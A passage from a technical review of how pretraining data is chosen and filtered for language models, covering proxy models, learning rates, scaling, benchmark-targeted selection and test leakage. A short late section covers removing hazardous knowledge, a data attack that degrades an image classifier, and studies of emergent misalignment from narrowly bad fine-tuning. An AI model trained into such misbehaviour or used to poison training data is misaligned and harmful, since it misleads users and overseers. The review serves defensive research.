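noise = standard deviation of the last checkpoints' scores / their mean

and divided the first by the second. Across benchmarks, this ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither signal nor noise predicted it well alone. HellaSwag, for example, has little noise, but corpora also differ little on it. Averaging a model's scores over several late checkpoints improved decisions at almost no cost.

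### The learning rate

Averaging over more seeds does not help when the training recipe itself favours one corpus. Wang and colleagues used a small GPT-2 model to compare DCLM-Baseline with a version that had stricter limits on phrases of five to ten words that recur within a page. Averaged over three seeds, DCLM-Baseline did better on both loss and benchmarks at the lower learning rate, but the stricter version did better on both at the higher one.

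To explain this, the researchers approximate what one training step does to the loss on a validation text, which the model does not train on. A step moves the parameters against the gradient g of the training loss, by a distance proportional to the learning rate η. If v is the gradient of the validation loss and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

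change in validation loss ≈ −η (v · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

The first term is the benefit of training on text that moves the parameters in a direction that also lowers the validation loss. The second term usually raises that loss, because the loss curves upwards along the step. It grows with the square of the learning rate, so it hardly matters at low rates but can determine the ranking at higher ones.

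As a made-up example, let v · g be 10 for corpus X and 9 for corpus Y, and let gᵀHg be 10,000 for X and 6,000 for Y. At a learning rate of 0.0003, one step lowers the loss by 0.00255 with X and 0.00243 with Y, so X looks better. At 0.0007, one step lowers it by 0.00455 with X and 0.00483 with Y, so Y looks better. The ranking flips at a learning rate of 0.0005.

Wang and colleagues therefore propose training proxies at a very low learning rate, between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, which is 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The expansion explains why rankings are stable at such rates, but it does not show that they are correct. In the made-up example, X ranks higher at a very low rate. But if each corpus gets its own best rate, one step lowers the loss by at most 0.005 with X and 0.00675 with Y, so a well-tuned model would do better with Y.

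The case for a low learning rate therefore depends on other evidence. The researchers prove a theorem about random-feature models, simple networks in which only the last layer is trained. If such a network is wide enough and its learning rate is low enough, it will very probably rank two datasets in the same order as an infinitely wide one. Real language models are trained in all their layers, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem.

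The experiments covered 23 corpora: ten mixtures from the Pile (an older collection of varied sources), C4, RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline and four stricter versions of it, and six blends of better and worse pages from the web corpus RedPajama-V2. The researchers tuned each target model separately for each corpus, searching over six learning rates, four batch sizes and three values of weight decay. They then compared how small and target models ranked the corpora. At standard learning rates, the rankings from three kinds of small model had Spearman correlations below 0.75 with the ranking from the tuned 774-million-parameter target. At learning rates below 10⁻⁴, all three correlations exceeded 0.92. The correlation was above 0.95 between the 125-million-parameter GPT-2, trained at 10⁻⁵, and a tuned billion-parameter target, Pythia-1B. The low rate also reduced variation between random seeds, and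 in a test with a 70-million-parameter model, the ranking was already reliable after about a quarter of the training steps.

The 0.95 may somewhat overstate the method's accuracy. It is based on loss on the Pile, the source of ten of the 23 corpora, and the researchers say that when a model is trained at a very low learning rate, its loss mainly reflects how similar the training text is to the validation text. But low learning rates also improved the rankings on nearly all the benchmarks tested. The target models had at most a billion parameters, and none was trained on the same text more than once, so the experiments did not test what happens when a strict filter leaves so little text that it must be repeated.

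### Which target ranking is the right one

Magnusson and colleagues, in *DataDecide*, differ from Wang and colleagues on what a proxy should predict. In *DataDecide*, the best corpus is the one that wins when all the target models follow the same rule for their settings, whereas Wang and colleagues compare corpora after the developer has found the best settings for each. The two studies roughly agree on how well ordinary proxies do, since a decision accuracy of 80% is equivalent to a tau of 0.6, which typically goes with a Spearman correlation of just under 0.8.

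Comparing blends at a single learning rate can lead a developer to choose too strict a filter. The RedPajama-V2 blends drew 50% to 100% of their pages from those that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted more easily, and the rest from those it predicted worst. At a learning rate of 0.003, a billion-parameter model did best on the blend with 70% easier pages. When the model used the best learning rate for each blend, its loss was more than 0.05 lower on the 50% blend than on the 70% blend.

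As with weight decay, tuning for each corpus seems the better aim, but the tuned result is harder to measure. The search above has 72 combinations of settings per corpus, and a coarser search can favour whichever corpus has its best settings on the grid. Such a search takes too much compute at full scale, so a real target model's settings fall somewhere between a fixed recipe and full tuning. A fixed recipe takes less compute, is easier for others to reproduce, and is enough when the corpora are so similar that their best settings should be nearly the same, as when a filter removes only a small share of the text. Repeating the proxy runs at another learning rate would show whether the ranking changes easily.

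### Effects that reverse with size

Even with well-chosen settings, a filter can help a small model and harm a large one. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, trained models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference works, and tested them on 20 benchmarks. They compared mixtures whose web text came from FineWeb-Edu, with its educational filter, with others that used RefinedWeb. The accuracy gains from FineWeb-Edu were:

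| | 240 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | +2.1 points | +2.5 points |
| Language inference | +5.0 points | −4.4 points |

Language inference means judging whether one sentence follows from another. A developer relying on the small models would have chosen the wrong corpus for this skill but the right one for science. The reversal was weaker but still present after the researchers fine-tuned the models to follow instructions. The evidence covers four benchmarks and two model sizes, and noise like that found in *DataDecide* could explain part of the reversal. Fan and colleagues advise developers to test at several sizes before committing to a corpus.

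Crossings of this kind have a simple mathematical form. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained more than 2,000 models of 100 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 filtered or rewritten versions of web text. For each version, they fitted the loss as a function of the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

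loss = A × D^(−α) + B × N^(−β) + E

A and B determine how high the loss starts, α and β determine how fast it falls, and E is the loss that remains with unlimited data and parameters. Filtering changed all five. Versions with a larger exponent also tended to have a larger coefficient, so their loss started higher but fell faster. For example, if the data term is 100 × D^(−0.2) for one corpus and 300 × D^(−0.25) for another, the first corpus is better up to 3.5 billion tokens and the second beyond that.

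The best corpus also depended on whether parameters, data or compute were scarce. Ardalani and colleagues recommend ranking corpora by fitted curves instead of by small experiments at one size. *DataDecide* found that extrapolation brought no gain for the same compute, which weakens the case for that advice. Some of Ardalani and colleagues' curves also extend far beyond the largest models in their study, so any point where two curves cross in that range is a prediction.

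A filter's effect can also grow with model size without changing direction. Rathi and Radford found that removing a domain from the training text hurts a model's performance on that domain more as compute increases.

### More compute, looser filters

Image-caption filtering gave an early example of a ranking that depends on compute. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) compared training on a pool of 128 million captioned images with training on the roughly one-tenth of it that a popular filter keeps. When training ran for 128 million examples, the filtered data led to an average score 7.5 points higher across 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million examples, the unfiltered pool gave better results. By then, training had used each filtered pair about 35 times and each unfiltered pair only three or four times.

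The researchers modelled an example's usefulness as halving after a certain number of repetitions, so a fresh, mediocre example eventually is more useful than an excellent one the model has seen many times. With another filter, keeping the top 10 to 20% of pairs worked best for short training runs, while keeping 40% worked best for the longest. Testing filters on a briefly trained proxy will therefore tend to lead to too strict a threshold for a target that trains for a long time on the same pool.

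Mohri and colleagues took this reasoning to its limit in their study of language models. They drew 670 million tokens at random from the DCLM pool and applied five filters:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
| Little repetition within the page | 45.3% |
| English pages only | 28.2% |
| All the RefinedWeb rules | 13% |
| The full DCLM-Baseline procedure | 2.1% |

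The researchers trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each corpus, for as many passes as were useful, and tuned weight decay for repeated text. Their main measure was the average loss on three cleaner collections: C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic textbooks and stories.

With little compute, the unfiltered pool was the worst corpus. For models of 330 million parameters and more, it became the best after enough training, and the larger the model, the sooner this happened. The 15-million-parameter model showed no sign of ever doing better with the pool than with any of the four looser filters. DCLM-Baseline keeps only 2.1% of the pool, about 14 million tokens, so it might have done worse only because it had too little text. But the pool still did better when the researchers gave DCLM-Baseline 100 million tokens. Benchmark scores were noisier but showed roughly the same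 trends.

They then added text that should have been useless or harmful. One kind was random strings of made-up words. The other was more web pages with their words shuffled, in amounts up to eight times the size of the pool. Both kinds harmed the smallest model, and the harm shrank as models grew. Models with 330 million parameters, trained for about 11 billion tokens, did better with shuffled pages than without them, except at the highest amount. Shuffled pages still show which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris", so models can learn something from them. The random strings had no such content, and they barely affected large models.

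Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can handle bad text with parameters that do not interfere with what it learns from good text. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model, in which unrelated tasks stop interfering with each other once the model has enough capacity for all of them. Extra capacity would not prevent a model from learning false statements, because enough pages placing Paris in Denmark would teach it the wrong country. But in a brief check of web pages on four MMLU subjects, pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one.

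The researchers repeated the comparison between raw text and text filtered by the RefinedWeb rules, using pools of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters, to predict the result for the full 240-trillion-token DCLM pool. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass over the 670-million-token pool before raw text won, about three over a 2-billion-token pool, and about ten over the 10-billion-token pool. Larger models needed fewer passes. The researchers extrapolated this trend in two ways, and both times found that raw text would start to win on the full pool near 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ for today's largest training runs, although they cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

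This is a long extrapolation. The full pool is 24,000 times as large as the biggest one tested, and a random sample of a few billion tokens contains far fewer duplicate pages than the whole does. One of the two methods assumes 600 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, using 10³⁰ operations would mean training a model of around 17 trillion parameters on some 40 passes over the pool. The researchers note that loss sometimes rose again after very many passes. They also didn't make this forecast for DCLM-Baseline, the stricter corpus that developers would be more likely to use.

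Quality filters therefore remain worthwhile in English at ordinary compute budgets. A model trained on a few trillion tokens uses only a small part of the available web, so it makes sense to select the better part, and Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to stay important wherever compute is the bottleneck. Where text is scarce, filtering could stop helping at a much smaller budget. Training a billion-parameter model for ten passes over 10 billion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 400 H100-hours at the speed of the DCLM runs. If the result carries over to a language with only that much web text, the RefinedWeb rules could do more harm than good even on a modest budget.

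## Choosing training data by optimising benchmark results directly

In every comparison so far, a developer first makes a filter and then trains proxy models to judge it. Developers can also use benchmark results to build the filter. The developer chooses a target task, and an algorithm searches for the documents that will make a trained model good at that task, without a prior definition of a good document.

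Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDm*, give the general form of the problem. Let P be the pool of documents, k the number to keep, and S any subset of that size. The best subset is

S* = arg min over S ⊂ P, |S| = k, of E[target-task loss of a model trained on S]

where E averages over the task's examples and the randomness of training. A developer can find the loss for one subset by training a model on it, but finding the minimum that way would take a separate model for every subset. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose 10 documents from 100, and the pool in *DsDm* has 217 million passages. Practical methods have to estimate which subset is good without trying them all.

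### Predicting the loss from the training set

A datamodel predicts a trained model's loss from the list of examples in its training set. The simplest kind is linear:

predicted loss = c + Σ θᵢ, summed over the examples i in S

Here c is a constant and θᵢ is the amount by which example i changes the loss, whatever else is in the set. Once the developer has these numbers, they only have to keep the k examples with the lowest θ.

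Suppose a developer wants a model that does well on a trivia quiz, and the pool consists of three groups of documents. Four proxy models give these invented results:

| Training set | Loss on the quiz |
|---|---|
| Encyclopedia pages | 2.9 |
| News | 3.3 |
| Product listings | 3.6 |
| All three groups | 2.8 |

The first three losses add up to 9.8, which equals 3c plus the sum of the three θs. The last loss, 2.8, equals c plus the same sum. Subtracting gives 2c = 7.0, so c is 3.5, and θ is −0.6 for encyclopedia pages, −0.2 for news and +0.1 for product listings. If the budget allows two groups, the datamodel predicts the lowest loss, 2.7, for encyclopedia pages and news, a combination on which nobody has trained a model. The prediction could be wrong if the groups interact, for instance because the news mostly repeats facts from the encyclopedia.

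Fitting θ by regression requires training thousands of models when there are millions of examples. Engstrom and colleagues used TRAK, an estimator that needs less compute. They trained four models of 125 million parameters on C4, computed each model's gradient on every passage in the pool, and compressed each gradient to 16,384 numbers. A model behaves roughly like a linear one when its parameters are close to their trained values. TRAK therefore treats training as a logistic regression on these gradients and uses a standard formula to estimate the effect of leaving out any one example.

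This took 1.2 billion forward and backward passes through a small model, or about 9 × 10²⁰ operations. That is more than four times the compute used to train the 1.3-billion-parameter model on which the researchers tested the result. The method is worthwhile only for a much larger target model, or for a developer who reuses the stored gradients for many target tasks.

The researchers first selected data for one task at a time and trained 125-million-parameter models on it. On each of four tasks, these models did at least as well as a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on random C4 text with ten times the compute. Two common filters that select text similar to the task often did no better than random selection. For SQuAD, a set of reading questions about Wikipedia articles, those filters selected formal prose, while the datamodel's selections included a sofa advertisement that contained a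 question to the reader.

They then selected data for three tasks together: SQuAD, questions from the quiz show Jeopardy, and LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage. On 15 other benchmarks, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this selection averaged 38.3%, compared with 36.3% when trained on random text. Training on random text required a 1.8-billion-parameter model and twice the compute to match the 38.3% average.

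The same idea takes much less compute when the developer chooses only the proportions of a few sources. *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained 512 models of 1 million parameters, each on 1 billion tokens from a different random mixture of 17 sources in the Pile. It then fitted a set of decision trees to predict loss from the 17 proportions, used them to score new mixtures (a million take under ten seconds), and averaged the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss. Training all 512 small models took about 2% of the compute needed to train one model of 1 billion parameters.

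The decision trees ranked 64 unseen mixtures for billion-parameter models with a Spearman correlation of 0.97. A linear fit reached 0.88, so the sources interact. The correlation is for loss, which is less noisy than accuracy. The mixtures also varied widely, which probably made them easier to rank than two similar filters.

Liu and colleagues' formal target was low loss on Pile-CC, the web portion of the Pile. Their billion-parameter model averaged 47.3% on 14 benchmarks, against 45.1% with the Pile's original proportions. Training on Pile-CC alone gave 46.8% without any search, so most of the gain came from using more web text. The benchmarks were not entirely held out, because the researchers chose Pile-CC after finding that, across 64 earlier models, loss on it correlated best with scores on nearly the same benchmarks.

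### Selecting without new training runs

Hundreds of public models already exist, trained on different data with different results. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, used 90 of them and trained none of their own to make the selection. They measured each model's loss on pages from 9,841 websites and its error on a target benchmark. A website scores highly if the models that predict its text well also tend to do well on the benchmark. For website j, the score is

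γⱼ = Σ sign(yₖ − yₗ) × (rankⱼ(k) − rankⱼ(l)), summed over all pairs of models k and l

where y is a model's benchmark error and rankⱼ is its position when the models are ordered by loss on that website. The algorithm takes all the text from the highest-scoring website, then the next, until it has enough tokens. A fastText classifier then learns to tell chosen from rejected websites, so that it can select individual pages.

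A correlation across existing models does not establish that training on a website will improve the benchmark score. The researchers partly address this with a theorem. It assumes that benchmark error rises with a weighted sum of a model's losses on the websites, and that no weight is negative. If text is then sampled in proportion to the weights, a lower training loss means a lower expected benchmark error. The algorithm follows the theorem only loosely, because some estimated weights are negative and each website has a limited amount of text.

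Thrush and colleagues published their experimental plan in advance, then trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and tested them on DCLM's 22 core tasks. Their selection beat DCLM's own classifier when both started from DCLM's base pool, and the lead grew with model size. It brought no benefit on a pool that DCLM had already filtered heavily, where the correlations all lay between 0.23 and 0.33 and so gave little basis for selection. These tests used the same tasks that had guided the selection, and in smaller runs aimed at single benchmarks, models typically did best on the targeted benchmark. There is therefore little evidence that the method helps on tasks it doesn't target.

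*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* introduces benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), which selects documents only by their similarity to benchmark questions. An embedding model turns the questions and a sample of 10 million web documents into vectors. BETR ranks the documents by similarity to each question and scores each document by its best rank. A fastText classifier learns to recognise the top-scoring tenth and then scores the whole pool. The selection involves no language-model training, although the researchers trained more than 500 models to evaluate the method.

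With ten common benchmarks as targets, BETR matched DCLM-Baseline's scores on those benchmarks using 55% of the compute. Similarity filters had failed in *DsDm*, and part of the difference seems to come from how similarity was measured. A classifier trained to separate benchmark questions from web pages averaged 59.7%, against 62.3% for BETR. Scoring documents by their average relevance to all questions, instead of their best match, also lowered scores by 4 points. The best share of text to keep rose from about 3% to 30% as compute grew from 10²⁰ to 10²³ operations. Goyal and colleagues found the same shift towards looser filters for image captions, but here it appeared without any repetition of data.

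### Measuring influence during training

All these methods fix the selection before the target model starts training, yet a page that helps a model early on may teach it nothing later. Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, give the example of a Wikipedia passage about American football. After 20,000 training steps it was among the most useful of 80,000 sampled texts, and after 30,000 steps it ranked around 23,000th. Their method therefore renews the selection every 10,000 steps:

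1. Starting from the current model, train for one step on a single sampled document and record how much the loss on a reference task falls. Repeat this for many documents, each time from the same starting point.
2. Fine-tune BERT, a small text model, to predict that fall from the document's text.
3. Score the corpus with BERT and draw a fifth of it for the next stage, favouring high scores.

With a billion-parameter model, the selection took 11.5% of the total compute. Using LAMBADA as the reference task, the model averaged 47.5% on nine other benchmarks, against 46.4% with random text from C4. The published errors for each benchmark imply a standard error of roughly 0.6 points for that difference, not counting variation between random seeds, so the gain is plausible but uncertain. Yu and colleagues also tried DsDm with LAMBADA as its only target, and it averaged 46.7%, a much smaller gain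 than the original study found with three targets. Neither study compared its method with DCLM's classifier, so it remains unclear whether these more complex methods beat a good hand-built filter.

Measuring the effect of a single training step also leaves out what happens to the model afterwards. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2025) takes the gradient through the entire training run. The method gives each training example a weight and calculates how a small change in that weight would alter the finished model's validation loss. It then adjusts all the weights to lower the loss, retrains and repeats.

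The calculation has to go back through every intermediate state of the model, and storing them all would take far too much memory. The researchers' algorithm stores a few states and recomputes the others by rerunning parts of training. For a run of T steps and a chosen number k, it stores about k × logₖ T states and takes about as much computation as 1 + logₖ T training runs. With 10,000 steps and k = 10, each gradient requires about 40 stored states and the computation of about five training runs. Ordinary training also tends to give infinite or useless gradients, so the researchers had to alter the training procedure to make the result change more smoothly with the weights.

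At DataComp's smallest scale, the method improved performance twice as much as the previous leading entry did. It also chose better fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a small Google model, than existing selection methods did. Neither result involves pretraining a language model, where computing each gradient would take as much compute as several full training runs.

Later work looks for versions that need less compute. *LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization* (2025) alternates between training the language model and training a second model that weights the documents in each batch. It trains the second model to lower the language model's validation loss, using the chain rule to compute the gradients. *DataRater* (2025) and *BLISS* (2025) also learn to score training data, and *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (2026)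 disputes the obvious loss for training such scorers.

### Training for the test

The obvious objection is that choosing data this way is training for the test, which makes it vulnerable to Goodhart's law. The score can rise while other abilities stagnate or decline, and the benchmark is no longer an independent measure of the filter's quality.

The BETR experiments bear this out. The researchers ran the method once with the ten common benchmarks as targets and once with 39 others, using models of 7 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens:

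| Selection | Ten common benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8% | 46.3% |

The selection that did best on the ten benchmarks came last on the other 39. Targeting a single benchmark had larger effects. In shorter runs, a model trained on data that BETR chose for MMLU scored 53.0% on MMLU, while a model trained on data chosen for HellaSwag scored 28.7% on the same benchmark, not far above chance.

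Leaked answers do not explain the gains. BETR selected text similar to the benchmarks' training questions, and using the test questions instead made almost no difference (62.4% against 62.3%). Removing web pages that overlapped with the test questions also changed little. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* argues that everyone already optimises for benchmarks, since developers try several filters and keep the one that scores best. That is true of DCLM, and a classifier can favour test-like text without anyone intending it. But this argument mostly shows that the objection applies to ordinary filters too, rather than answering it.

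Held-out tasks provide a better answer. BETR aimed at the 39 benchmarks did as well as DCLM-Baseline on the ten it had not targeted, and *DsDm* doubled the value of its compute on 15 benchmarks outside its targets. How much this proves depends on how different the held-out tasks are. Grouping the 15 benchmarks in *DsDm* by subject, with three in each group, gives these averages:

| | Random text | DsDm |
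|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 27.1% | 33.0% |
| World knowledge | 29.7% | 34.3% |
| Symbolic problems | 9.0% | 9.4% |
| Commonsense reasoning | 54.8% | 54.4% |
| Language understanding | 61.2% | 60.5% |

Nearly all of the gain is in the two groups that most resemble SQuAD and Jeopardy. The model learned something that carries over to new questions, but this is well short of a general improvement. Targeting more tasks helps. With BETR, scores on the ten held-out benchmarks hardly changed as the number of targets went from one to five, then rose steadily with more targets. A developer who selects data this way should target many tasks and hold out others that differ from them in both subject and format.

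### Reversing the sign

The same mathematics could produce a hazard filter. The developer would look for the subset that makes a model worse at a forget domain, the knowledge to remove, without making it worse at a retain domain, the knowledge to keep:

S* = arg max over S of E[forget-domain loss − λ × retain-domain loss]

The constant λ sets how much damage to the retain domain the developer will accept. With linear datamodels, the filter would remove the examples with the lowest θ(forget) − λ × θ(retain).

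Data selection can make models worse. When Engstrom and colleagues trained a model on the passages their datamodel rated worst for SQuAD, it did much worse than one trained on random text, even though many of the passages contained questions and answers. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* reports an attack on an image classifier's training data that cut its accuracy from 92% to 78%, whereas the best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91%.

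*Bergson* (2026), which presents a software library for tracing model behaviour to training data, applies the idea to hazardous knowledge. The researchers took a 7-billion-parameter model from *Deep Ignorance*, which EleutherAI had pretrained on strongly filtered text, and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from a collection of hazard-related text that accompanies WMDP. They estimated how much each token contributed to the model's performance on WMDP's biology questions, removed the top 10% and trained again. Loss on the questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing 10% of tokens at random. The researchers clearly identified tokens that mattered, but the 0.062 increase corresponds to only about a 6% rise in perplexity, and the experiment filtered fine-tuning data, not a pretraining corpus.

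Two papers target harmful behaviour rather than knowledge. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) flags training examples whose gradients resemble those of known unsafe outputs. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly bad examples makes a model misbehave more broadly. It removes the most influential examples and retrains with 12 random seeds. Estimating influence from half the evaluation questions worked as well as using all of them, which suggests the method was not just fitting individual questions.

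Removing knowledge is harder than adding it when several sources teach the same thing, and linear datamodels handle this case badly. Suppose lock-picking instructions appear in both manuals and forum posts, and either source is enough for a model to learn them. The loss on a lock-picking test is 3.0 with either source or both, and 4.0 with neither. Leaving out only one source doesn't change the loss, so an estimator that leaves out one source at a time gives both a θ of zero, and the filter removes neither. Overlooking one of two duplicates does almost no harm when selecting for quality, but a hazard filter has to find both. The developer would therefore need to score related documents as a group, or remove the most influential ones, retrain and score the rest again.

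## When a quality filter favours text that looks like the test

BETR ranks pages by their likeness to benchmark questions on purpose. An ordinary quality filter can have the same bias without anyone intending it, so a higher score after filtering has several possible explanations. Filtered text can raise a benchmark score in four ways:

- The filter keeps leaked test items. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, a report on a family of French-English language models, describe a website that published much of MMLU's electrical engineering section with answers and explanations. The DCLM data include that site, and a model that has read it may simply recall the answers.
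- The filter favours the test's format or style. Many short questions with direct answers, on any subject, teach a model how such text continues. Nemotron-CC's instruction-like text may have helped small models with lettered options in this way.
- The filter favours the tested topics. In a comparison of 50 million documents from each of five corpora, *CuraWeb* (2026) found that 19% of FineWeb-Edu was about science and 18% about health. MMLU has many questions on both. A model trained on this text really does know more science, but it may know less about other things.
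- The filter makes the model more capable in general. If it removes lists of keywords and garbled pages, the model spends its training on text that teaches more, and it also improves on tasks that look nothing like the test.

Comparing two filters on one benchmark cannot separate these four explanations, because each would produce a higher score. A varied set of benchmarks can distinguish a general gain from the other three if some tests differ from the rest in both subject and format. A developer has to change the questions or the corpus to tell leaks, format and topics apart.

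### Filtering too hard

This concern predates current filters. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, discarded about 98.7% of the Common Crawl text, and developers commonly assumed that stricter filtering gave better data. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, tested that assumption with a similar filter. The filter used a fastText classifier trained to distinguish OpenWebText2, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, from unfiltered Common Crawl. Gao ran it at six strengths, discarding between 41% and 93% of the documents, and trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 40 gigabytes of text from each.

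Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. Accuracy on some tasks stayed near chance or was too noisy to show a trend, but on almost every task the strictest filter was not the best.

Gao suggested Goodhart's law as the cause. The classifier measures likeness to OpenWebText2, which is only loosely related to quality. As the threshold gets stricter, pages are selected more for superficial features that the classifier happens to score highly. To check this, Gao measured how much of the surviving text resembled books. A filter that selected good writing in general should have raised that share, since bad web pages don't resemble books. Instead, the share stayed level until the filter had discarded about 60% of documents, and then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear even earlier.

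Gao did not expect the exact thresholds to carry over to other classifiers or tasks, and they did not carry over to DCLM's classifier, which did best at the strictest threshold tested. This is possibly because DCLM's examples of good text look more like benchmark questions than Gao's examples from OpenWebText2 do. If a filter and its tests share a bias, the tests may never show the harm that Gao saw.

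### Test items hidden in web text

Godey and colleagues measured this bias directly. They took 35 test items: 15 from MMLU, 10 from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 10 from GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They turned each item into a document containing the question, any answer options and the solution, then mixed these documents with 99,965 pages from FineWeb. Four quality classifiers then ranked all 100,000 documents.

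DCLM's classifier placed every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked test items highly, though less consistently. The researchers' own classifier, trained to recognise accurate, clear and generally useful writing, did not noticeably favour them.

If such items have leaked into a corpus, a filter makes them more common by a factor of

share of leaked items kept / share of all documents kept

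Suppose a pool of 1 million pages contains 10 leaked items, or 1 in 100,000. A filter that keeps the top 5% leaves 50,000 pages. If all 10 leaked items survive, they make up 1 in 5,000 pages, so leaked items appear 20 times as often, on average, in a training run with a fixed number of tokens. If only five survive, leaked items appear 10 times as often. The maximum increase is therefore 20-fold at this threshold and 10-fold for a filter that keeps 10%.

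Godey and colleagues attribute the classifiers' behaviour to their training examples. DCLM's question-and-answer examples resemble a test item with its solution, and FineWeb-Edu's focus on school teaching favours exam questions and worked solutions. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by retraining the classifiers on other examples. The hidden items were also unusually tidy, and a test item that really leaked into the middle of a cluttered page might rank lower.

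Leaks that a text search can find are rare to begin with. *FLUX* (2026) searched about 62 million documents for exact or near-exact matches with nine benchmarks and found 243, or about four per million. A twentyfold increase would bring that to about 80 per million. To check whether leaks explained DCLM-Baseline's scores, Li and colleagues removed the MMLU and HellaSwag questions they could find in it and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model. Scores rose from 51.8% to 52.7% on MMLU and from 77.9% to 78.4% on HellaSwag, so copied questions probably do not explain the corpus's success on those tests.

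Godey and colleagues found some evidence to the contrary. The exact text of 24% of MMLU's questions appears in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model whose developers used DCLM text, but only 1% appears in its predecessor's. Some of these matches are too generic to mean anything, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", and the two corpora differ in more than their filters. OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the others. However, Godey and colleagues' own 8-billion-parameter model, trained on a different corpus, showed the same gap, so the matched questions may just be easier.

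### Higher scores without a better grasp of good text

If a filter worked by finding text like its trusted examples, a model trained on its output should predict those examples better. As Nait Saada and colleagues found with ARC-Easy, strict filtering can instead raise scores while making those predictions worse. Their explanation starts from what the classifier computes. An ideal classifier, trained on equal numbers of trusted and ordinary pages, gives a page the score

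score = p(page in trusted set) / (p(page in trusted set) + p(page in web corpus))

where each p is the probability of that page under the distribution in question. The score depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a page scores highly if it is much more typical of the trusted set than of the web, even if it is unusual in both.

Suppose a trusted set is 80% explanatory prose and 20% exam questions, while the web corpus is 40% explanatory prose and 0.1% exam questions. Prose is twice as common in the trusted set as in the web corpus, so it scores 0.67. Exam questions are 200 times as common, so they score 0.995. A strict filter keeps the exam questions and drops the prose. A model trained on the result gets better at exams but worse at predicting prose, which makes up most of the trusted set.

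The experiments fit this account. Nait Saada and colleagues divided one trusted set, KnowledgePile, into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring group and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring group. The high-scoring groups were also the closest to ARC-Easy in an embedding model's vector space. In effect, the classifier also filters the trusted set, giving the highest scores to the text most like the benchmark.

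A filter that favours text resembling the test can select text that is more useful for training than the trusted text itself. Researchers used a small set of instructions and answers to select a fifth of a web corpus as a new trusted set. A model trained on that set scored 50.1%. They then used the set as examples for a second filter, which kept only the top 1% of pages, and a model trained on those pages scored 53.8%.

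Some of what the classifier learns has little to do with quality. When the trusted texts were short, the classifier favoured short web pages. This bias persisted when the researchers used only longer trusted texts, and disappeared only when they also matched the length of the ordinary pages.

Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a demanding test of quality, in which text A is better than text B if a model trained on A predicts B better than a model trained on B does. When they made corpora with different shares of word-scrambled documents, the less scrambled corpora mostly passed this test against the more scrambled ones. Corpora selected by classifier score showed no such order. The researchers conclude that these filters mainly align training text with the benchmarks, and that they are useful more for removing bad pages at scale than for finding a small set of excellent ones.

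To isolate the effect of style, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49 out of 5, and the averages from two Nemotron-CC classifiers rose from about 1.2 to 1.6. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the pages went from a score of 2 or less to the usual threshold of 3. With FineWeb-Edu's classifier, average scores rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers examined.

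Part of the increase may be justified, since a clear rewrite of a messy page could be better training text. The researchers did not train any models on the rewritten pages, so their experiment shows that the classifier responds to style but not how much that affects the resulting model.

### When likeness to the test is useful

Favouring the tested topics is not necessarily a fault. People who use a model for study or work may well want it to know more about science and health than about celebrities. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, measured how much of a filter's benefit comes from such preferences. They sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing, and recorded how two quality filters changed the mix. They then drew random pages in the same proportions and trained billion-parameter models on 29 billion tokens of each kind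 of text:

| Training text | Average of nine tests | MMLU | Perplexity on held-out text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality filter | 51.6% | 30.3% | 12.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu's filter | 54.2% | 34.3% | 14.7 |
| Random pages in FineWeb-Edu's mix | 53.8% | 33.2% | 12.9 |
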